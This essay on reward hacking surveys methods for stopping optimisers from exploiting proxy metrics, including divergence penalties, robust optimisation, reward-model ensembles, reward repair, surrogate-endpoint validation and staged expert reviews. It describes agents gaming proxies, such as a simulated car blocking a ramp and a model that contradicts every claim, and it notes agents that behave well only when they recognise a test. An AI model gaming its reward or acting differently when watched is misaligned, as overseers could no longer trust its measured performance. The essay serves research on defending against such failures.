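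### Why a dose series is too thin

The models in a dose series lie along a single curve in the space of possible models. If the reference distribution includes only these models, old(y) is zero for every other model, and switching to one makes χ² infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem excludes this case, so its bound does not apply. Adding doses extends the curve or fills it in, but doesn't cover models off the curve. Even a perfect correlation doesn't help, because the penalty is then zero times infinity, which is undefined.

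The proof also works for a distribution over trained models, so the developer could choose a wider reference. For example, the reference could assign a small probability to the model that contradicts everyone and split the rest equally among the five models tested.

| Probability of the contradicting model | Correlation of benchmark and review scores | χ² if the developer switches to that model |
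|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.74 | 999 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 99 |
| 5% | −0.37 | 19 |

Including the bad model makes the distance to it finite but lowers the correlation. If it is included at 5 per cent, the benchmark no longer counts as a correlated proxy. A correlation therefore means little unless the developer states the distribution behind it and that distribution covers what the optimiser may do. A developer who has never thought of a model that contradicts everyone is unlikely to include one.

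### Experiments with a distance penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach on five tasks. In the traffic task, a few automated cars share a simulated motorway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The target is a short average journey time, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Under ordinary driving, faster traffic goes with shorter journeys. But when the researchers optimised speed alone, an automated car stopped on the ramp and blocked everyone behind it. Average speed rose because traffic on the motorway no longer slowed for merging cars, but the drivers on the ramp waited indefinitely.

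Of the other proxies, one leaves out the political damage from pandemic lockdowns, one gives the cost of insulin more weight than a patient's health, and one rewards a robot for standing where a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth is a small reward model for a chatbot, with a larger reward model as the target. In all five tasks, proxy and target were correlated under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy alone gave a worse result than the reference policy.

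The table shows median target scores over five runs; higher scores are better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. One penalty uses KL divergence to limit changes in the agent's choice of action in each situation. The other uses χ² divergence and also limits changes in which situations the agent encounters.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the target |
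|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

The χ² penalty achieved most of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only about a tenth of it in the pandemic task, where a good policy may have to behave very differently from the reference policy.

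The glucose task shows why limiting individual actions may not be enough. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy at every decision, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee that the target improves. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

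These results are better than a developer could count on, because the researchers used the target to choose the strength of each penalty. In the traffic task, the best strength of the χ² penalty gave a score of −1.15, while a penalty a quarter as strong gave −54.35. A developer who could not measure the target might not know whether the penalty was strong enough to prevent that drop.

### Optimising for the worst plausible target

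Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, address the uncertainty about the target directly. They consider every possible target that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train an agent to do well on whichever is worst for it. In standard deviations, the worst possible target gain is

rG_P − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G_P²).

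For the earlier case with r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, this gives a bound of 0.13 when χ² is 2.25 and −0.24 when it is 4. These bounds are only slightly better than Laidlaw and colleagues', so the original bound was already close to the best possible from the correlation alone.

The correlation still places no limit on how bad an action could be if the reference policy never takes it. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the earlier method sometimes took such actions. That method estimates the distance between the two policies with a neural network that learns to tell their behaviour apart, and the network had been trained too little. Training it for longer reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues detected no such actions in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they acknowledge that the network may have missed them.

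Their agents had better worst-case scores than agents trained with the earlier method, and competitive scores on the actual target. However, the worst-case scores exclude runs in which an agent went beyond the reference policy's behaviour, and the guarantee fails in those runs.

The method also requires a value for r, and there is no principled way to choose one. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Choosing r this way avoids using the true target, but a good worst-case score doesn't show that the assumed correlation is right.

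A second version assumes the target is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This rules out many implausible targets and shows which features leave a policy most vulnerable. But its advantage was smaller on targets that included features missing from training, such as journey time.

### Several reward models instead of one

Another cautious approach is to score each answer with several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and all five give a second answer a score of 3. The first has the higher average, at 3.4, but the second ranks higher if the optimiser uses each answer's lowest score. The second also ranks higher if the optimiser subtracts half the variance from the average, because the first answer's score falls to −0.52 while the second's stays at 3.

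Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in an experiment like Gao and colleagues', with a larger reward model as the target. Best-of-n selection showed no over-optimisation under either cautious rule with up to 12,500 samples. The plain average worked when the training preferences were accurate, but led to over-optimisation when the researchers reversed a quarter of them.

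Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final target score. Combining several models therefore let the optimiser search more freely.

This approach depends on at least one model giving a bad answer a low score. Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same data, varying only the random seed, so the models could easily make the same errors. If the developer trained five reward models only on conversations in which the user is wrong, all five might give high scores to answers that contradict the user, even when the user is right. Liu and colleagues also tried combining reward models in their chatbot task and found only a limited improvement over the reference policy.

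### Repairing the proxy during the search

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, let the search leave familiar behaviour and use what it finds to correct the proxy. An agent first optimises the original proxy. People compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and the system uses their preferences to learn a correction to add to the proxy. The agent then optimises the corrected proxy, and the cycle repeats. In the traffic task, people would see the blocked ramp and prefer ordinary driving, so the system would lower the score for blocking the ramp.

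The learning rule is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where it already matches people's preferences. Where it doesn't, the rule is weighted towards lowering the score of the rejected behaviour rather than raising the score of the preferred one. This works especially well when the proxy's main fault is overrating bad behaviour. The rule gradually relaxes both restrictions in case the main fault is a different one.

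Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the optimal policy for the corrected proxy stays the same from one round to the next, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people make no mistakes, compare every relevant pair of behaviours, and judge each behaviour by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. It also assumes that the corrected proxy agrees with all their answers.

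In experiments on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, and always improved on the reference policy. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random, because that policy only has to provide a useful comparison. But the researchers simulated the human preferences from the true target, with some random errors. Real people might miss a subtle harm or disagree about how serious it was.

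Optimising the corrected proxy for longer gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually gave worse results in the glucose task. A stronger search can find errors that earlier rounds didn't reach, so a repaired proxy may need further repair whenever the optimiser improves. The method also has to produce bad behaviour before anyone can correct it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with real patients.

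### Limiting the strength of the search

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports its Goldilocks' law with a model in which the agent starts from a distribution over policies chosen without any information about the environment or the target. The agent then maximises λ times the expected proxy score, minus the KL divergence from the starting distribution, where λ represents optimisation pressure. A small λ therefore keeps the agent near its starting distribution.

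Maximising this quantity multiplies each option's probability by e^(λP), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. As λ rises from zero, the average target initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and target over the starting options. A small enough λ therefore raises the average target whenever the two are positively correlated over those options, however bad the proxy is elsewhere.

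Suppose the starting distribution in the hypothetical benchmark assigns a probability of 0.1 per cent to the contradicting model and divides the rest equally among the five tested models.

| Pressure, λ | Chance of choosing the contradicting model | Average review score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 87.9 |
| 0.07 | 1.0% | 89.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 89.3 |
| 0.2 | 19% | 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 44.6 |

The best pressure improves the average by less than two points, while choosing the highest tested dose would have given 92. Four times the best pressure, or a little more, is disastrous.

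The theorem requires some of the starting policies to be better than others in the true environment. Even then, it shows only that some proxy and some level of pressure will improve on the starting point. It does not show whether a particular developer's proxy is good enough or how much pressure to apply. Developers already limit pressure by stopping training early or keeping a model close to its starting point, but to find the best stopping point they would still have to measure the target as pressure rises. Weaker optimisation also gives up some of what a more capable agent could achieve, and the paper treats reducing the risk without that sacrifice as an open problem.

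## What would validation across the explored space require?

A developer who wants the optimiser to search freely needs to know how closely the proxy matches the target on everything the search might select. The error bound described earlier would be enough. If proxy and target never differ by more than ε anywhere in the explored space, the option that scores highest on the proxy has a target value within 2ε of the best available.

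Good average agreement does not establish such a bound. Suppose an optimiser chooses among 10,000 models whose true review scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The proxy matches the true score for 9,999 of them but gives a worthless one a score of 101. The correlation between proxy and target is above 0.999, and the average error is about 0.01 points, but the optimiser will still pick the worthless model. A developer who reviewed 100 models at random would have a 1 per cent chance of including it.

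Developers use a proxy because they cannot measure the target for every candidate. They can either spread the measurements they do make over many families of interventions or focus on the candidates most likely to reveal errors in the proxy.

### Leaving out one family

A developer can prepare for an unfamiliar family of interventions by treating a familiar one as if it were new. The developer measures the proxy and target in several families, fits the relation between proxy and target on all but one family, and uses it to predict the target in the family left out. Repeating this for each family shows how well the relation transfers.

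Medical researchers do something similar with trials. Sternberg, Squifflet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer*, combined nine randomised trials with 1,075 patients. All the patients had surgery, and some also had chemotherapy based on the drug cisplatin. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. For each trial, the researchers calculated hazard ratios (HR), which compare the rate of events in treated and untreated patients, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. They then fitted a line through the nine results:

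ln HR(overall survival) = 0.057 + 0.708 × ln HR(disease-free survival).

Among individual patients, the correlation between disease-free and overall survival was 0.89. But a developer of new drugs needs to know whether treatments that delay relapse also extend life. In a linear fit across trials, treatment effects on disease-free survival explained only 69 per cent of the variation in effects on overall survival (95 per cent confidence interval 34 to 100).

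When Sternberg and colleagues left out each trial in turn, the omitted trial's survival result always fell within the 95 per cent prediction interval. They also tested the line on a Spanish trial from outside the analysis. The line predicted a hazard ratio for survival of 0.53, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.83, and the actual figure was 0.38. This is a fairly weak success, because the interval allowed a reduction in the death rate of anywhere from 17 to 66 per cent.

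The relation may also depend on the patients. The line explained 96 per cent of the variation among patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but only 11 per cent among those whose cancer had.

All nine trials tested cisplatin-based chemotherapy, so the trial left out always belonged to the same family as the others. Sternberg and colleagues call for further studies of treatments that work differently, such as immunotherapy. A developer who leaves out one dose or one random seed has the same problem, because the fit still includes other members of the family. To test transfer between families, the developer has to leave out a whole family.

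### The surrogate threshold effect

The share of variation explained has no obvious pass mark. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that perfect prediction would require a value of 1, which is impossible in practice. At any lower value, some uncertainty about a new treatment remains, however large its trial.

Statisticians therefore also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, which Weir and Taylor describe as the minimum effect on the surrogate needed to conclude that the treatment also improves the outcome. According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, Germany's health-technology institute, IQWiG, accepts a surrogate if the studies are reliable and the lower confidence limit for the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome is above 0.85. If the upper limit is below 0.7, it considers validation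 impossible. For cases in between, it uses the surrogate threshold effect.

For bladder cancer, a new treatment's hazard ratio for disease-free survival would need to be at or below a threshold of 0.46 to 0.66, depending on how many deaths its trial was expected to record. Chemotherapy achieved 0.70 across the nine trials. A new drug with the same effect on disease-free survival would therefore miss the threshold even in a large trial, although chemotherapy significantly improved overall survival.

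The developer of the hypothetical benchmark could calculate a similar threshold. Suppose that across many families the review score rises by an average of 0.2 points for each point gained on the benchmark, and that families scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the line is known precisely, the 95 per cent prediction interval for the change in a new family's review score is 0.2 times the benchmark gain, plus or minus 5.9 points. The benchmark would have to rise by more than 29 points before the interval excluded a fall in the review score.

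This calculation makes a large gain in the proxy reassuring, which can be a mistake when an optimiser produced the gain. The model that contradicts every claim gains 60 points on the benchmark, easily passing the threshold, but its review score falls by 64. The interval applies only to changes like those tested, and an unusually large gain is a reason to suspect that the change is unlike them.

### Scoring by the worst family

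*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) studied 24 formulas meant to indicate how well a trained neural network will perform on new data. It compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting, such as depth, width, learning rate or the amount of training data. For each change of setting, it counted how often a formula predicted the wrong direction of change.

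Earlier researchers had averaged such results over many changes, but an average can hide a complete failure. A formula that is always right in 19 families and always wrong in the twentieth has an average error of 5 per cent. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore scored each formula by its worst result. In about 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 formulas was wrong every time for at least one change of setting, though some did well on average.

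Most of the formulas correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but the effects of changing depth and width were much harder to predict. One of the better formulas worked when depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it went from 4 to 5. A developer might have treated depth changes as a single family and tested only the change from 3 to 4.

Noise can make this kind of score too harsh, because a proxy tested in enough families will look bad in one by chance. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the networks' performance differed too little to measure, which left only 328 of 4,000 changes of width. A developer who can run only one review per family should at least repeat the review for the family where the proxy did worst before giving up on the proxy.

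Dziugaite and colleagues don't expect any formula to hold under every conceivable intervention. They give the example of a simple classifier whose predictions depend on the direction of its weight vector but not on the vector's size, or norm. Among classifiers trained in the usual way, a small norm can be a sign of good performance. But halving all the weights after training halves the norm and leaves every prediction the same, so a search for small norms could keep halving the weights indefinitely without improving performance.

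### Past experiments in online testing

Online businesses have far more past interventions to learn from than drug companies, because they run thousands of experiments and can eventually compare the fast metric with the slow outcome in many of them.

In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2025), Zito, Greaves and colleagues at Google used 300 experiments on a recommendation system to build a proxy for the long-term number of daily users. They then checked it on more than 500 related experiments from the next six months. When the long-term effect was statistically significant, the proxy detected it 72 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an early reading of the daily number of users. The proxy never showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The researchers have seen such reversals in other analyses, but in less than 1 per cent of experiments.

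This is much better evidence than a dose-response test in one family. It still depends on Zito and colleagues' stated assumption that future experiments come from the same distribution as past ones. They consider this reasonable because most of the experiments are small adjustments to the same recommendation algorithms. That reason would not apply to an agent with permission to redesign the system, because its changes would not be small.

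Netflix judges proxies by estimating what the total effect on the long-term outcome would have been if a given rule had been used to decide every past experiment. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) estimate that a new rule would have increased this total by 33 per cent across 123 tests, and Netflix adopted it. The total reflects the size of each mistake, which a count of reversals does not. But it can also hide a rare disaster among many small gains, so it is better suited to a company that can withdraw a bad change than to a developer who can't.

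Past experiments can also make a bad proxy look good. If the users who see the new version happen by chance to be more enthusiastic than the others, they will click and subscribe more, even if the new version affects neither. Chou and colleagues point out that collecting more experiments of the same size doesn't remove this bias. They split the users in each experiment into parts, using some parts to choose the winning version and the rest to measure its benefit.

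A proxy with a good record can still lead to some wrong decisions. *PROXIMA* cites an earlier Netflix study of 200 tests, in which predictions after 14 days were 95 per cent consistent with results after 63 days. The precision of launch decisions was 79 per cent, so the later results did not support about one in five launches that the early predictions favoured.

### How many families are enough?

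Suppose the developer draws n families at random and finds that raising the proxy never lowers the target in any of them. If a fraction q of all families reverse, the chance of this clean result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Families tested, with no reversal | Share of all families that could still reverse |
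|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A dose series counts as one family here, however many doses it contains. The earlier calculation gave a chance of about half a per cent that the next family would reverse after ten with similar slopes. That was more optimistic than the table because it assumed that the slopes follow a normal distribution. The table's figures don't depend on how the slopes are distributed, but they hold only if the developer drew the families at random.

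In practice, no one has a complete list of families of interventions to draw from. The developer will test the kinds of change that come to mind or that other researchers have published, and an agent may find others.

The figures also describe the chance that one randomly chosen family reverses, whereas an optimiser tries many and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose 5 per cent of families reverse and these allow the highest proxy scores, as contradicting every claim does on the benchmark. A search will then end with a reversing family whenever it tries one, which happens 64 per cent of the time with 20 random families and over 99 per cent of the time with 100. If the reversing families had ordinary proxy scores, the chance would stay at 5 per cent. The developer therefore needs to know which families reverse and what proxy scores they allow, as well as how many there are.

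### Letting a search choose the test cases

If the danger is that a search will find unusual cases, the developer can search for them first. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) proposed this for comparing models of human vision, because no sample of images can cover all the possibilities. Even if each pixel could only be dark or light, an image of 1,000 pixels would have about 10³⁰¹ versions.

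Their method compares two models at a time. It holds one model's score constant and searches for the images that the other scores highest and lowest. If people can easily see a difference between these two images, the model that scored them equally must be failing to capture it. The method then swaps the models' roles.

For example, one theory defines contrast as the difference in brightness between a square and its background, while another divides this difference by the brightness of the background. For a square of brightness 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 90 on a background of 80, the first theory predicts equal contrast, while the second predicts contrasts of 1 and 0.125. If people see much more contrast in the first square, this single comparison shows that the first theory is wrong.

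Wang and Simoncelli used the method on two measures of image quality. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels, and SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. The search started from noisy photographs and found pairs of images with equal squared error in which one looked very good and the other had lost much of its structure. It also found visibly different images with equal SSIM, so neither measure was fully right. Five people then judged 200 pairs. At medium and high noise, they distinguished the pairs with equal squared error much more reliably than the pairs with equal SSIM, which suggests that SSIM is the better measure.

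Later researchers have adapted the idea to other problems. *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* (Ma, Duanmu and colleagues) uses it to choose among several models when people can measure only a few samples. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) applies it to image classifiers, selecting pictures from a large unlabelled collection instead of creating new ones. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) compare neural networks as models of human vision, using cases on which their predictions differ.

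The developer could compare the benchmark with a second inexpensive measure, such as another model's judgement of overall helpfulness. The developer would search for models with the same benchmark score but very different scores on the second measure, and experts would review those. This could expose the model that contradicts everyone, as long as the second measure penalises needless disputes. If neither measure detects a flaw, the flaw won't make their scores diverge and the search will miss it.

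Wang and Simoncelli stress that their method can show that a model is wrong but not that it is right. The search may get stuck before it reaches the most revealing images, so failing to find a fault is only weak evidence that the model is right. The search may also produce images so unnatural that the model's failures on them hardly matter. This second objection is weaker for a proxy that an optimiser will use, because the optimiser may produce unnatural cases too.

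### Pilot runs of the optimiser

A more direct test is to run the intended optimiser briefly and measure the target on its highest-scoring outputs. Ding and colleagues' study of image metrics worked much like this, and revealed faults that had not shown up on the standard image collections.

The pilot should use the same kind of optimiser as the final search. Wen and colleagues found that the test that best predicts a reward model's performance under best-of-n selection is not the best one for reinforcement learning. The developer should also review several different high-scoring candidates, because the top ten may be nearly identical.

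A pilot makes fewer attempts than the search it is meant to predict, so it can miss failures that the search is likely to find. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces a bad change that gets the top score. A pilot of 100 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one such change, while a full search of 2,000 has an 86 per cent chance.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) discusses a related problem in training large AI models, where researchers try out ideas on small models first. One group accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from experiments that used a thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions often fail when the training data or other parts of the method change along with the scale. The paper concludes that small experiments alone can't show whether their results will hold at a larger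 scale, so researchers also have to run larger ones.

They also warn against saving money by scoring a model on only part of a benchmark and estimating its score on the rest. Recent work has found that these estimates fail for the best-performing models, which are the ones a search is supposed to find.

### Target checks during the search

Because a pilot can't cover the whole search, the developer should keep measuring the target while the search runs. For launches at Google, Zito and colleagues recommend giving some users none of the changes launched on the basis of the proxy, and comparing those users with everyone else over a long period. The comparison measures the combined effect of all the launches, including harms too small to detect in any one experiment. They also refit the proxy to recent experiments every five or six months.

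Repeated checks lose their value if the developer keeps using the same conversations, because selection favours whatever scored too high on them by chance. New conversations remove that error. But if the agent sees the results and adapts to them, the review becomes part of the proxy, as the competition leaderboard did for Amazon's system.

Revealing less about the result of each check gives the agent less opportunity to fit the errors in the review. An agent that receives only a pass or a fail from each of ten checks can get 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences of answers, while one that receives a whole number from 0 to 100 each time can get about 10²⁰. Giving the agent no result is safer still, although it may then continue in a direction that the developer already knows is bad.

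The developer also needs a rule for stopping, preferably written before the search starts. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40 per cent chance of at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error among the checks, which allows 0.5 per cent for each. *PROXIMA* mentions more refined methods, such as group-sequential designs and always-valid confidence sequences, that let an experimenter monitor results and stop early. These methods assume that the experimenter is monitoring the true outcome. If the developer applies them to the proxy, they can prevent mistakes about whether the proxy has risen, but not about whether the true outcome has improved.

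### A protocol for the benchmark example

Suppose the developer can afford 60 expert reviews, each covering 500 new conversations with one model. If review scores fall between about 80 and 90, chance moves each result by about 1.5 points. The developer could use one review on the original model and one on each of 59 different families. If the families were a random sample and none reversed, this would show that fewer than 5 per cent of families reverse. But no reviews would be left for the models that the agent finds.

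The following division seems more useful. The numbers are a judgement, and a developer who knew more about the agent might choose others.

| Stage | Reviews | What the experts review |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | The original model, four times |
| Known families | 20 | Ten kinds of change, each at a low and a high dose |
| Disagreements | 8 | Models on which the benchmark and other cheap measures disagree most |
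| Pilots | 12 | The top four distinct models from each of three short searches |
| Full search | 10 | Two models at each of five checkpoints |
| Final comparison | 6 | The chosen model and the original, three times each |

The ten kinds of change should include different data, different losses, different prompts and a few combinations. Testing two doses per family is enough to catch some curves that rise and then fall, and further doses would provide little information about other families. The developer can treat a family as reversing if the benchmark score rises and the review score falls at least 5 points below the baseline average. A fall that large would rarely happen by chance, even across 20 reviews.

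Suppose that in the first pilot the developer finds the model that contradicts every claim, and responds by making half the claims in the benchmark true. The new score is 0.5P + 0.5A, where P and A are still the percentages of false claims corrected and true claims accepted. The contradicting model now gets 50, compared with 67.5 for the original. Rescoring every saved model takes minutes, so the developer can compare the new scores with all the earlier reviews without paying for more reviews.

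The second pilot might then find a model whose P is 10 points higher and whose A is 9 points lower. Its benchmark score rises by 0.5, but its review score falls by 5.2, because four in five claims in real conversations are true. The developer can correct this by making four in five of the benchmark's claims true, and the third pilot tests that version. The reviews that led to these repairs aren't independent evidence that the repaired benchmark works, so the later stages need new reviews.

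In the full search, the checkpoints could come after 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 attempts. At each one, experts review the model with the highest benchmark score and the high-scoring model that differs most from it. The agent does not see the results. The developer pauses the search if the leading model's review score is at least 5 points below the previous leader's or, at the first checkpoint, the baseline's. If the models are equally good, the chance of a false alarm across all five checkpoints is below 5 per cent. The rule could miss a decline of two points at a time.

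The final comparison can detect such a decline. With three fresh reviews of each model, a difference of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison also tests the chosen model directly, so it does not depend on the benchmark being valid for every other model the agent could have built.

Even this comparison can miss rare harms. If none of the chosen model's 1,500 reviewed conversations contains a particular serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2 per cent. For a model that has a million conversations a day, that would be 2,000 failures a day.

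### Open-ended searches and unmeasurable targets

If an agent can write any program, no one can list the families it might try or draw a random sample from them. The developer can report that the proxy passed certain tests, but cannot calculate a value of ε that holds for everything the agent might try. The evidence becomes less relevant when the developer gives the agent more time, new tools or a more capable underlying model, because each enlarges the explored space. Varied benchmarks like those in Anthropic's experiments, or limits on the search, can reduce the risk but do not make an open-ended space testable.

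All these designs also require someone to measure the target at least occasionally. That may be impossible if the outcome will take decades to appear or if experts can't tell whether an AI model's answer is right, and unacceptable if the only way to observe a failure is to let it harm people. The developer can then compare the proxy only with other proxies, and their agreement could reflect a shared fault. A similar difficulty arises when an agent behaves well only if it recognises a test, because experts can review the conversations they see but not how the agent will behave after they stop looking.
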